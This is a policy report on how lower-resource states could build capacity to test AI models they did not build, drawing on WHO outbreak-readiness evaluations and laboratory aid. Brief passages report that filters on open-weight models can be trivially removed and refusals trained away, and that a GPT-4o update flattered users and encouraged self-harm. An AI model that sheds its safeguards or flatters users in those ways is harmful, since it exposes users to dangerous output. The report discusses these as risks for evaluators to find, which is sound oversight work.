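# Building national capacity to evaluate and oversee AI models in lower-resource states: lessons from biosafety and outbreak-response assistance

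## What a state needs to evaluate an AI model it did not build

National capacity to evaluate AI models is a state's ability to find out what a model can do, how it fails and whether it is fit for a particular public use. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable models. Many other countries use such models in clinics, schools, government offices and farm advice services, often without the means to test them. International organisations and donor governments have spent two decades helping many of the same countries with the comparable task of keeping laboratories safe and detecting disease outbreaks early. That experience is relevant to how outsiders might help them test AI.

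A lower-resource state is a low- or middle-income country with no frontier AI developer (a company that trains models at the leading edge) and little public money, computing power or specialist staff for testing AI. These states vary widely. Egypt has developed Karnak, a national Arabic language model that its public administration already uses, and Nigeria has developed Atlas, which covers its three major languages and Nigerian-accented English. Both examples come from *AI governance in Africa*, a 2026 case study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that draws on a workshop of officials and experts from 12 African countries. Uganda and Togo were still preparing national AI strategies. Internet access also varies. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, puts stable internet access at 38 per cent of Africans in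 2024, against more than 77 per cent of people in Southeast Asia and in Latin America and the Caribbean. Governments' concerns differ by region too. Dias lists AI-enabled fraud in Southeast Asia, environmental damage and respect for indigenous languages and data in the Pacific islands, and human rights in Latin America.

An evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI model can do and how it fails. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or misbehave, so that its faults can be recorded and fixed. An audit checks a system and its operator against stated criteria and ends in a documented judgement. The developer trains the model, and the deployer is the ministry, company or other body that puts it to use. A health ministry that installs a chatbot for rural nurses, for example, is a deployer. Its evaluators might ask the chatbot 500 questions about drug doses and count the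 wrong answers, while a red team might try to trick it into disclosing patient records. An auditor would check whether the ministry runs the system in line with data protection law.

### Downloaded weights and company interfaces

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers decide how much access to give outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a scale of access, from models nobody outside the company can use, through chatbots and programming interfaces, to weights that anyone can download, and then to releases that include the training code and data. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Most open-weight models come without their training data, so a government that downloads one still cannot see what the model learned from.

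A user of a company's interface sends text to the company's servers and gets text back. The company can monitor the requests, ban the user, block certain answers and replace the model. A ministry that holds the weights can run the model on its own machines, inspect the model's internal workings and repeat a test a year later on exactly the same file. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it on additional data, such as text in a local language. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that the operator pays only for computing, that no data go back to the developer, and that the developer cannot change or withdraw a model that a service relies on.

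Open-weight models also have weaker protections. Companies commonly place filters around a model to block harmful requests and answers, but anyone with the weights can trivially switch those filters off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Further training can undo the refusals built into the model itself. The developer also cannot recall a release. In the paper's example, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of its closed model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A developer can publish corrected weights, but each deployer has to notice, download and install them.

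Governments with small budgets have good reasons to accept these terms. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and commercial developers have little incentive to serve small languages. Ugandans speak more than 40 languages. In October 2025, Uganda's government and the non-profit Sunbird AI launched Sunflower, a fine-tuned version of Qwen 3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, Sunbird's chief executive said at the launch that big technology companies would not cover these languages because they were not economically viable. *Sunflower* (Akera, 2026) describes two versions, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, and reports that they comprehend most Ugandan languages better than other models do.

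At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached its score on a composite index. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. The lag in hacking ability looks longer. AISI put it at four to seven months in July, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis for Epoch AI, put it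 at six to seven.

Few lower-resource states can run the models behind those figures on their own hardware. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). At one byte per parameter, its weights fill about 2,800 gigabytes of memory, compared with 32 for the larger Sunflower model. A single high-end AI chip holds roughly 80 to 300 gigabytes. A small public team can host and adapt a model of Sunflower's size, but it would have to buy or rent a cluster for one of Kimi's size. A composite index also gives little idea of how well a model answers in Luganda. The model on a ministry's server is therefore likely to be more than three months behind the frontier, and the published indices do not show how much more.

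### The parts of the task

Evaluating a model for public use involves choosing what to test, running the tests, judging the answers, acting on the findings, and repeating all of this when the model changes. A country may be well equipped for one of these tasks but unable to do another.

Choosing what to test takes almost no computing power but a great deal of local knowledge. It requires officials who know the service, lawyers, social scientists and some of the people the system will affect, and most of the money goes on their time. Imported tests can miss what matters locally. One widely used test of bias covers age, disability, gender, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation, but not caste, and Dias describes how evaluators in India had to rework it or write new ones. A public body also needs the legal power to make ministries disclose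 which models they use and for what. Otherwise it will have to choose tests without knowing what is in use. One body can hold the power to decide what an evaluation measures and how to interpret it (design authority) while another controls the computers, data and funds (infrastructure authority).

Running the tests takes engineers skilled in machine learning, programming and statistics, as well as chips that most countries do not have. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. States can rent chips, and Dias puts the price on one commercial cloud service between about $500 and $64,000 a month, depending on the chips. Legal restrictions can also make testing harder. To comply with data protection and data localisation rules, AICE Africa, a research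 organisation in Kenya, had to assess AI safety using costly methods that leave data on local devices.

How deep the tests must go depends on what the state needs to know. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) holds that ordinary question-and-answer tests give only a lower bound on the harm someone could cause with downloaded weights. It calls for audits with full access to a model's weights and internal states, and for tests of versions that others might make by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the model. This advice is for developers about to release a model publicly, whereas a ministry with a chatbot for nurses mainly needs to know about the exact version it will run.

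That version may behave differently from the one the developer released. The China Media Project asked Sunflower several political questions in Luganda, three times each. When asked why Uganda's members of parliament, who set their own salaries, earn so much, Sunflower answered that the pay reflected their hard work and attracted top talent. Alibaba's Qwen models readily describe the same salaries as a public controversy. A few questions are weak evidence, and they do not show which step in the adaptation changed the answer. But they are reason enough to test the adapted model, even if someone has already tested the original thoroughly.

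Judging answers in local languages takes slow human work. To adapt the bias test for India, evaluators checked its question templates by hand, employed annotators to confirm that the questions made sense locally, machine-translated them into seven languages, had human translators check the translations, and devised new measures, all before running their first experiment. They scored the answers with an automated judge, an AI model that grades another model's output. An automated judge saves wages but needs additional computing power, and it may be weak in the language it is grading. Akera notes that leading models do well in widely spoken languages such as Swahili and Yoruba, while coverage of others is uneven. Somebody therefore has to pay fluent speakers of each language, preferably ones who also know medicine or farming, to check a sample. If the questions come from real patients or citizens,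 those speakers need lawful access to them. Masakhane, a research community that works across Africa, has already done some of the groundwork by developing open benchmarks covering more than 100 African languages.

Acting on the findings depends above all on legal authority. The OECD found that most African countries have institutions with relevant mandates, such as data protection authorities and telecoms regulators, but that these have limited technical capacity to assess risks specific to AI. Someone in the regulator has to understand a test result well enough to defend a decision based on it. If a closed model needs fixing, the state can press the vendor to do it, but it may have no contract with the developer of an open-weight model. In that case the deployer has to fine-tune the model again, add filters, confine it to safer uses or replace it. Each of these costs money, and fine-tuning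 also needs chips. Dias reports a fear among developing countries that rules binding foreign AI companies would bring diplomatic or trade retaliation. A rule that binds only the state's own ministries should carry less of that risk.

Users modify the models they download, and better models keep arriving. Moonshot said it would release Kimi K3's weights at the end of July 2026, and it released those of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Dias estimates that mapping a country's risks and designing and running tests can take several months or more, so an evaluation may be out of date soon after it ends. Repeating it requires stored tests, recurring access to computing power, a rule that makes retesting a condition of continued use, and staff who stay. Trained staff often leave for better pay abroad, and the OECD found that stable funding for monitoring and maintenance is often missing after a pilot project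 ends. Even large developing countries spend little. Dias compares initial allocations of roughly $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil with the $82 million and $65 million that the United States and the United Kingdom gave their AI safety institutes in 2025.

### Biosafety, outbreaks and outside help

Biosafety is the set of practices, equipment and building features that keep laboratory workers from infecting themselves and pathogens from escaping by accident. Laboratory biosecurity guards against theft, misuse and deliberate release, though many writers use "biosecurity" for all protection against harmful organisms and toxins. Many countries grade laboratories by four containment levels. At biosafety level 1, staff work on an open bench with microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. Level 2 covers moderate hazards such as salmonella and adds restricted access and ventilated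 cabinets for work that produces droplets. Level 3, or BSL-3, is for agents that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and requires self-closing double doors and constant inward airflow. Level 4 is for pathogens such as Ebola virus, which staff handle in sealed suits with their own air supply or through the gloves of a closed cabinet.

Laboratories are one part of a wider system for catching outbreaks. The International Health Regulations (IHR), a binding agreement that the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2005, oblige countries to maintain core capacities for detecting, assessing, reporting and responding to health emergencies. *Leveraging International Health Regulations (2005) to enhance health security* (Elhakim, Hamid and colleagues, 2025) describes the compulsory self-assessment that governments complete every year,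 which covers 15 capacities through 35 indicators. These capacities include surveillance, laboratories, health services and the laws that let officials act. In the WHO's Eastern Mediterranean Region, which stretches from Morocco to Pakistan, self-assessments for 2022 averaged 86 per cent for surveillance and 60 per cent for policy and legal instruments, which had been the weakest capacity in 2021. The scores deserve some suspicion because governments graded themselves.

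Outside help with these capacities takes two forms, external assessment and capacity assistance. In an external assessment, people from other countries or international bodies review what a state can do. One example is the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), a voluntary review in which an international team checks the scores a country has given itself, then issues scores and recommendations. Capacity assistance is the money, equipment, training or staff that allows a country to do the work itself. Elhakim and colleagues describe how assessment is meant to lead to assistance. A government turns the JEE's recommendations into a national action plan, and donors help pay for it, including the Pandemic Fund, which was created in 2022 for low- and middle-income countries. Either form of help can also occur without the other, as when donors equip a laboratory that no assessment called for.

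The two fields are worth comparing because in both, a state must watch for hazards that cross borders, which takes scarce specialists, expensive equipment and legal powers it may lack. Outsiders have also already tried many ways of helping with health, from scoring countries to building laboratories and training staff on the job. One large difference is that a pathogen has no vendor to document it, license it or answer to a customer for its faults. Another is that AI models change within months, while a laboratory can use much the same procedures for tuberculosis for years. Laboratory standards are also older and more settled. The WHO published the first edition of its biosafety manual in 1983, whereas ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, dates from 2023, and many certification bodies in developing countries do not yet have the money or staff to work with it.

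## The Joint External Evaluation of outbreak readiness

In the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), foreign experts check the scores a government has given itself for outbreak readiness. The World Health Organization (WHO) approved the JEE in February 2016. By June 2026, 126 countries had taken part, according to WHO's *Joint External Evaluation* portal page. Many of them are lower-resource states, so the JEE provides a long record of what outside reviewers can learn about such states and what the states get in return.

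### Why governments' own reports lost credibility

The International Health Regulations (IHR) took effect in June 2007 and gave states until mid-2012 to build the required capacities. Governments were supposed to report each year on their own progress. *Joint External Evaluation* (Bell, Tappero and colleagues, 2017) recounts that states got two extensions of two years each, yet by 2016 only a third reported that they had complied. All but one of the 196 states sent in at least one report between 2010 and 2016, but most skipped some years.

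The Ebola outbreak of 2013–2016 in West Africa prompted WHO to check countries' reports. In March 2015, when the virus threatened to spread beyond Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, WHO's regional offices sent teams to see whether other countries could cope with an imported case. In the Eastern Mediterranean Region, 84 per cent of the countries visited had reported contingency plans for their points of entry (airports, ports and land crossings), but the teams found such plans in 30 per cent. All of the countries had reported a multisectoral committee, which brings health officials together with those responsible for matters such as agriculture and borders, but the teams found one in 25 per cent.

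Part of the gap may come from different definitions. Bell and colleagues note that the annual questionnaire and the Ebola checklist served different purposes, and an airport could have a general emergency plan that did not meet the checklist. This explains the gap in committees less well, because visitors should be able to find a committee that coordinates ministries whatever the disease. Officials did not necessarily lie, since a ministry might honestly report a committee that existed by decree but had never met. The comparison covers one region and two items, but the differences are too large to dismiss.

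In November 2014 a WHO review committee had already recommended combining self-evaluation with peer review and voluntary external evaluation. The Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of governments and international organisations launched that year, tested its own external assessment in Georgia, Peru, Portugal, Uganda, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. In January 2016 WHO, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and other partners met in Cairo to merge that tool with WHO's own. The compromise left the annual self-report compulsory and made the external check voluntary.

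### From a government's request to a national plan

A government starts by writing to WHO through the organisation's country or regional office. It then brings together officials from health, agriculture, animal health, security and other fields to score the country with WHO's questionnaire. *Joint external evaluation of the international health regulations (2005) capacity*, a study of South Sudan, describes a team of 25 people from ministries that included justice, petroleum and immigration as well as health. The team scored the country from 16 to 20 October 2017, after a week of preparatory meetings.

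WHO picks the visiting team, usually 8 to 12 specialists, from an international roster. The team reads the self-scores before arriving. Over about a week, the visitors discuss each of 19 technical areas separately with national experts, visit sites such as laboratories, hospitals and border posts, and brief the ministries at the end. A careless self-assessment weakens the rest of the evaluation. Bell and colleagues point out that without documents the visitors cannot verify weaknesses or give credit for strengths.

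WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool* (2022) prescribes a "peer-to-peer, consensus-based approach" to the evidence, so the visitors and the national experts have to agree on each score. Officials are more likely to act on a low score they have agreed to than on one imposed on them. But a score set by agreement is open to bargaining, and a government might want a high score for its reputation or a low one to attract donors.

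Along with the scores, the two sides agree on three to five priority actions for each technical area, or 57 to 95 in all. The government reviews a draft report, and WHO then publishes the final version on its website. Publication is supposed to be standard, but WHO's portal listed 105 reports in June 2026, compared with 193 missions. The government is then expected to write a national action plan for health security, with costs, and seek funding at home and from donors. WHO recommends repeating the evaluation every four to five years.

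### The scale and the 2022 edition

The 19 technical areas fall into four groups. Eight cover prevention, including laws, financing, food safety, immunisation and biosafety. Three cover detection, which includes laboratories, surveillance and staff. Five cover emergency response, and the last three cover border posts, chemical accidents and radiation. Each area has between one and six indicators, each scored from 1 to 5.

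One indicator in the surveillance area rates a country's early warning system. Such a system combines routine counts of listed diseases with reports of unusual events, such as a cluster of unexplained deaths that a village leader or a newspaper notices. The levels below paraphrase WHO's wording.

| Score | General meaning | What the early warning indicator requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no capacity | The country lacks the elements of the capacity | No finished national strategy or guidelines for surveillance |
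| 2, limited | Work has started | Guidelines exist but staff do not yet apply them; the system works without systematic immediate or weekly reports |
| 3, developed | The elements exist, but their future is not secure | National staff apply the guidelines; immediate and weekly reports include laboratory results |
| 4, demonstrated | The elements exist and have secure funding for a few years | Provinces or districts apply the guidelines too; routine counts and event reports feed into each other |
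| 5, sustainable | The capacity works and will last, and the country helps others build theirs | Local health services also take part, the system covers all hazards, and the country regularly tests, reviews and updates it |

A country reaches a higher level only when it meets every condition of the levels below. A country whose national institute publishes excellent weekly reports and has combined both kinds of surveillance still scores 3 if its provinces ignore the guidelines. The evaluators look at evidence such as sample reports, databases and plans, and ask, among other things, whether at least 80 per cent of reporting units send complete reports on time. None of the five levels depends on how quickly the country detected its last outbreak.

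The first edition of the tool had 48 indicators and the second, published in 2018, had 49. The third edition, which WHO wrote after reviewing the lessons of COVID-19, has 56. It still has 19 areas, but WHO separated financing from law, merged emergency preparedness and emergency operations centres into one area, and made infection control and the provision of health services areas of their own. The new indicators include ones on the ability to call up extra staff in an emergency, the verification of reported outbreaks, mass vaccination during epidemics, supply chains, research, and gender equality. WHO also added questions on vulnerable groups and dropped the separate indicator on electronic surveillance tools.

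These revisions make a country's scores harder to compare over time. A country evaluated in 2017 and again in 2024 answered somewhat different questions each time, so a change in its overall score reflects both real progress and changes in the test. Evaluators of AI models will have to choose between updating a test and keeping its scores comparable more often, because the models change much faster.

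Average scores across countries vary considerably by area. On the May 2025 dashboard of WHO's *Joint External Evaluation*, immunisation had the highest average at 69 per cent, followed by surveillance at 64, while biosafety and biosecurity had the lowest at 40. Such percentages can mislead because the lowest possible score is 1, not 0. When researchers divide a country's points by the maximum, a country with no capacity in any area still gets 20 per cent, and one with an average score of 2, "limited capacity", gets 40.

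### All 47 countries of the African region

WHO's African region, which covers most of the continent, was the first to evaluate all its members. Mainland Tanzania hosted the world's first JEE in February 2016. By April 2022 all 47 countries in the region had completed one, and the island of Zanzibar had been evaluated separately. In December 2022 coverage in WHO's other regions ranged from 6 to 81 per cent. *Implementing Joint External Evaluations of the International Health Regulations (2005) capacities* (Fall and colleagues, 2023) gives the organisers' account.

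Most governments volunteered for an evaluation, but WHO had to persuade some. It sent advance teams to several countries to explain the benefits to senior officials, and it invited officials from reluctant countries to watch a neighbour's evaluation, after which those countries went ahead with their own. Progress also depended on having a dedicated manager. In the first half of 2016 the region completed three missions, which Deloitte Consulting coordinated. That July WHO hired a consultant solely to manage JEEs, and six more followed before the end of the year. By the end of 2018 the evaluations had reached 81 per cent of the region's countries.

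The 48 missions used 360 specialists from 88 organisations, who made 607 trips in total. The median team had 12 members. Only 22 people served as team leaders, and one of them led 15 missions. Experts in biosafety, antimicrobial resistance, border health, chemical accidents and radiation were hard to find, as were experts who could work in French, Portuguese or Spanish. WHO had written the tools in English, and late translations delayed some evaluations. The organisers enlarged the pool by recruiting national experts they met on one mission for missions to nearby countries.

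Fall and colleagues name WHO, the European Union and the CDC as the main funders but give no cost per mission. As a rough estimate from the staffing figures, 607 trips of about a week each add up to nearly 12 years of one person's time, not counting travel, preparation and report writing. Host countries also put in their own staff time, and South Sudan's self-scoring alone occupied 25 people for a week.

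A week is also short for examining a whole country. The organisers kept the fourth day for field visits, but some important land crossings were hundreds of miles from the meeting room or in areas too dangerous to reach easily. National holidays cut some visits to four days. Participants whose offices were nearby often got called back to work. Some ministries sent nobody with the right expertise, so the visitors couldn't judge those areas properly. The visitors also had little time to check whether provinces and districts could do what the capital said they could. This last weakness is the most serious one for a country where most outbreaks start far from the capital. The 2022 edition partly addresses it by giving some attention to the lower levels of government.

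Even so, the evaluations had effects that the scores did not measure. In some countries, animal health and human health officials had barely worked together before the JEE brought them together. Some visiting experts worked for donor organisations and had funding ready when they found a gap their employer could pay to close.

### Plans on paper and plans in practice

After the evaluations, 46 of the 47 African countries wrote national action plans, mostly for five years. *Spatial and temporal distribution of infectious disease epidemics*, a study of the same region, draws on 30 plans with cost estimates. These ranged from about $7 million for Eswatini to $700 million for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The study puts the total for the whole region at $7–8 billion, or about $2.50 to $3 per person a year.

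Even two and a half dollars a head must compete with many other demands on a health ministry's budget, and treatment for people who are already ill usually takes priority. Maruta and Moyo (2022), in *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, note that African Union governments pledged 15 per cent of their budgets to health. Ten years later, 26 of them had raised the share they spent on health, but only Tanzania had reached the target.

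Uganda had its JEE in 2017 and launched a plan for 2019–2023 in August 2019. *Contribution of the one health approach to strengthening health security in Uganda* followed 96 of the plan's activities in five areas, including laboratories and surveillance, until October 2020. By then, staff had fully carried out 8.6 per cent of the activities, and 65 per cent were in progress. The low completion rate is no surprise, because the plan was only 14 months into a run of several years and half of that time fell within the COVID-19 pandemic. The funding figures are more informative, because 22.9 per cent of the activities had no money even though the government had already launched the plan. Another 40.6 per cent had some funding, and 36.5 per cent had full funding.

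No comparable figures exist for all countries, partly because so many plans are secret or incomplete. *An incomplete picture* (Weets, Eaneff and Katz, 2024) found that by September 2023 only 9 of the 82 countries with a finished plan had published its costs line by line. Without line-by-line costs, donors cannot see which activities lack money, and researchers cannot add up the funding gap across a region. By April 2026, 98 countries had written at least one plan, according to WHO's *National Action Plan for Health Security* portal page. They had written 127 long-term plans but only 50 of the one- or two-year operational plans that turn a strategy into scheduled work. WHO's regional breakdown marked 46 of the 127 long-term plans as outdated and only five as still within their implementation period.

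Fall and colleagues, who are among the organisers, warn that low- and middle-income African countries may be reluctant to go through more assessments unless they can expect funding to follow. The web page for WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool* listed 116 participating countries by the end of May 2022, and the total rose by only ten in the next four years. This slow growth fits that concern, though it may have other causes. Most recent missions, however, have been return visits, which shows that many governments thought a second round worthwhile.

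### Whether higher scores mean better protection

If JEE scores measure readiness, countries with higher scores should handle outbreaks better. The most direct test is to compare an evaluation with a later emergency. In *Validating Joint External Evaluation reports with the quality of outbreak response*, Garfield, Bartee and Mayigane (2019) did this for Ethiopia, Nigeria and Madagascar. For each country, they compared the JEE's scores and comments with the strengths and weaknesses identified in a review of a later large outbreak. Three reviewers independently rated the agreement on each relevant indicator as low, medium or high.

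JEE scores mostly matched how countries had responded, and where they differed, countries had generally responded somewhat better than their scores implied. Garfield and colleagues attribute this partly to the JEE, because governments that had learned where they were weak asked for international help sooner, even before they had made any lasting improvement to their health systems. If that is right, an honest assessment has some value even when nobody funds the action plan.

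Three countries are too few to establish this, however. The study had no comparison group of similar countries without a JEE, so the faster requests could have had another cause, such as the memory of Ebola. Reviewers who read both documents may also see agreement more readily than someone who had to predict the outbreak review from the JEE alone. The study also came from people close to the programme, since Bartee had already co-written the CDC-led account by Bell and colleagues. Its main strength is still its close reading of cases, because it compares a specific weakness with what happened when that weakness mattered, while the larger studies compare totals.

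The first of these, *Analysis of results from the Joint External Evaluation* (Gupta, Kraemer and colleagues, 2018), combined the JEE scores of 55 countries into an index and compared it with measures of health and wealth. The index had a rank correlation of 0.84 with life expectancy and −0.87 with deaths of children under five, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the JEE probably measures public health capacity accurately. The main difficulty is that the index's correlation with national income per head was almost as strong, at 0.81.

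Rich countries tend to have more laboratories and better laws. They also have cleaner water, more doctors and better-fed children, all of which reduce deaths from infection whether or not the country is ready for an outbreak. Wealth can therefore confound the comparison, producing a link between scores and survival even if the capacities in the JEE contribute nothing. Within Africa, where incomes vary less, most of the links were weaker. The correlation with life expectancy fell to 0.34 and with income to 0.17, and only the one with child deaths remained statistically significant. This would be expected if wealth explained much of the worldwide pattern, though a sample of 23 countries with similar scores would also make a real link harder to detect.

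Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, studied 91 countries, whose median score was 50 per cent of the maximum. After adjusting for the share of people over 65, access to health services, national income, democracy and tourist arrivals, they found that higher scores were still associated with fewer deaths from communicable diseases in 2019, before the pandemic. Each extra percentage point was associated with a fall of 0.03 in the logarithm of the death rate. If this is the natural logarithm, that means about 3 per cent fewer deaths per point, or roughly a quarter fewer for a country ten points ahead.

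In the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, countries with higher scores had more recorded deaths per head at three months, after adjustment for age, health services, health spending, democracy and the strictness of government restrictions. At six and twelve months, there was no clear relation between scores and deaths. Jain and colleagues suggest that the JEE may suit small outbreaks of known diseases better than a pandemic of a new one.

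That reading goes a little beyond the data. The deaths in the 2019 figures come largely from diseases that are always present, such as tuberculosis and pneumonia, and a country can reduce those deaths through ordinary clinics without ever having contained an outbreak. Adjustment also removes only the part of wealth and good government that the chosen statistics measure. The study supports the weaker claim that the scores contain some information about a country's control of infectious disease beyond what its income and age structure would predict.

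The apparent failure of JEE scores in the COVID-19 result may be due partly to incomplete death counts. A country records a COVID-19 death only if someone tests the patient or recognises the illness. In April 2020 the United States had carried out nearly 4 million tests and Nigeria nearly 7,000, although Nigeria has almost two thirds as many people. Good laboratories and surveillance raise both a country's JEE score and its count of deaths. Jain and colleagues tried to allow for this by using the share of tests that came back positive, since a high share suggests that many cases go unnoticed, but even at twelve months 32 countries lacked the data.

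A later study of 96 countries, *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), found much the same pattern. Countries with higher scores recorded more infections, which the paper also attributes to better testing. Scores were not significantly related to the share of patients who died, but higher scores were associated with fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia. The paper compares the United States, which scored 82 per cent, with Bangladesh, which scored 46. The United States recorded four times as many COVID-19 deaths per head, but it also has a much older population.

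This study deserves less weight than its size suggests. It adjusts only for age and urbanisation, so differences in wealth could explain the results. It links high JEE scores to higher measles vaccination, but measles vaccination is itself one of the JEE's indicators. Its data summary also gives an average of 276,323 COVID-19 deaths per million people and an impossible maximum of more than 3 million, so some of the columns are probably mislabelled.

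Maruta and Moyo studied the first 120 days of the pandemic in 42 African countries. They used both the JEE and the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security publish. The index's makers rate 195 countries from outside, without asking permission, and include things the JEE leaves out, such as political risk and the general strength of the health system. According to the GHS Index's *Other Resources* page, they also give extra weight to capabilities, as distinct from capacities. The 42 countries averaged 40 per cent on the JEE and 32 per cent on the index, and the two sets of ratings agreed fairly well.

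Neither the index nor the JEE scores predicted much about reported cases. The index categories showed no significant relation to them. The seven countries with a JEE score of at least 50 per cent reported more cases per head on the first day than the other 35, perhaps because they had more travellers or caught the first cases sooner. By day 90, countries with stronger laboratories had fewer reported cases than the rest (122 per million against 298), as did those with stronger surveillance (145 against 377). But by day 120, the countries with higher scores for emergency preparedness and for border posts had more cases. With 19 technical areas and three dates, a few differences will look significant by chance, and one country can easily change the result for a group as small as seven.

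### Having a capacity and using it

Even with perfect data on deaths, the scores might have predicted COVID-19 outcomes poorly. Jain and colleagues note that the JEE mainly assesses whether policies, procedures and systems exist, because their quality is harder to demonstrate. It barely measures scale, so a laboratory that can identify a new virus earns credit whether it can run fifty tests a day or fifty thousand. During the pandemic, presidents and prime ministers made many of the main decisions, rather than the public health agencies that the JEE examines, and the results also depended on whether people were willing to keep their distance and wear masks.

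The same gap can occur in AI oversight. A ministry may have a written policy on testing chatbots, a committee and a trained officer, and still deploy a faulty model because the minister wants it before an election. A questionnaire about AI readiness would record the policy and the committee, but might not show whether the ministry follows the policy.

Defenders of the JEE reply that such studies judge the tool by a purpose it never had. WHO describes the first evaluation as a baseline from which a country can measure its own progress, and the results as a way to identify urgent needs and direct resources to them. Jain and colleagues accept that WHO did not design the tool for comparing countries. An overall score hardly matters for planning, but it helps a health minister to learn that the provinces do not report on time. Garfield and colleagues found that such details were mostly accurate.

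The reply is a good answer to anyone who ranks countries by their total scores, but it does not fully answer the criticism. Jain and colleagues respond that a country with more of the necessary components of preparedness should, other things being equal, do better in an epidemic. If it does not, the plan may be directing scarce money to the wrong components. A planning tool should also be judged by whether its plans are funded and carried out. The evidence from Uganda and WHO's count of outdated plans suggest that the JEE is better at finding gaps than at getting them closed.

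### Timing the response: the 7-1-7 target

WHO's monitoring framework includes two other voluntary exercises that assess performance more directly. In a simulation, officials act out an emergency, and in an after-action review they review their response to a real one. The 7-1-7 target, which Tom Frieden and colleagues at the non-profit Resolve to Save Lives proposed in 2021, reduces such a review to three intervals. A country should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its start, notify the responsible public health authorities within 1 day of detection, and complete a set of early response actions within 7 days of notification. These include starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory, treating patients safely and informing the public. WHO's African regional office has adopted the three intervals as targets in its strategy for 2022–2030.

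To use the target, officials reconstruct the dates of an outbreak and look for the cause of each delay. If a nurse saw the first patient on day 2 but the sample reached a laboratory on day 12, a courier would help the country more than another strategy. This review is much less work than a JEE, so a national team can do it for every outbreak without waiting for foreign evaluators or the next JEE in five years.

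Bochner and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response to public health threats in five countries*, applied the target to 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Detection was on time in 22 events, notification in 29 and early response in 20. The countries met all three targets in 11 events, or 27 per cent. Notification, which mostly takes a phone call or a form, was on time more often than detection and early response, which depend on alert clinics, working laboratories and people in the field. The figures do not show that using the target made countries faster, because the events were already over when the researchers applied it.

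A ministry that runs an open-weight model could usefully time its response to failures in a similar way. It could record when a chatbot for nurses first recommended a dangerous dose, when somebody noticed, when the responsible office heard about it, and when that office corrected the model or switched it off. Seven days may be far too long for a service that answers thousands of questions a day, so the ministry would have to choose its own limits. The developer of a downloaded model cannot withdraw it from the ministry's server, so the last interval depends entirely on local capacity.

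Speed can also mislead as a measure. Undetected outbreaks never enter the record, so a country with very weak surveillance can look better than it is. A country that improves its surveillance may start to find outbreaks that have been spreading for weeks, which lengthens its average detection time even though its performance has improved. The starting date is also often an estimate, since investigators have to work back from the first known patient. A small country with two outbreaks a year learns little from their timings about its readiness for hazards it has not yet faced, such as a radiation accident. It can check that readiness in advance only by reviewing its plans, equipment and staff.

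## Donated high-containment laboratories and biosafety programmes

On average, countries score lowest on biosafety and biosecurity in the JEE. A new laboratory is the most visible help a donor can give, and since the 1990s foreign governments, foundations and development banks have built or equipped many of them in lower-resource states. BSL-3 laboratories are the most contested. Some have served national disease programmes for years, while others stand idle because nobody pays for the electricity.

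### Why donors build laboratories

Many of these laboratories exist to test for tuberculosis. Technicians can see the bacteria under a microscope, but laboratories have traditionally had to grow them for weeks to find out which drugs still kill them. This produces large numbers of live bacteria, which staff may inhale if something spills. Countries also need laboratories for outbreaks, because sending samples abroad to confirm Ebola or Lassa fever adds days of delay. Researchers need them near participants in vaccine and drug trials. Some governments, above all the US government, fund laboratories mainly for security, to keep dangerous pathogens in a few guarded buildings that thieves and terrorists cannot easily reach.

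The National Academies' *Developing Norms for the Provision of Biological Laboratories in Low-Resource Contexts* (2019) describes several approaches donors take, as outlined by experts who met in Amsterdam. The US Department of Defense builds large, fully equipped laboratories, such as those in Tbilisi and Almaty. Canada has supplied modular units to Nigeria and Sierra Leone. Japan upgrades existing laboratories and trains their staff over decades. The French Pasteur Institutes, the oldest of which date back 130 years, send their own scientists and train local ones alongside them.

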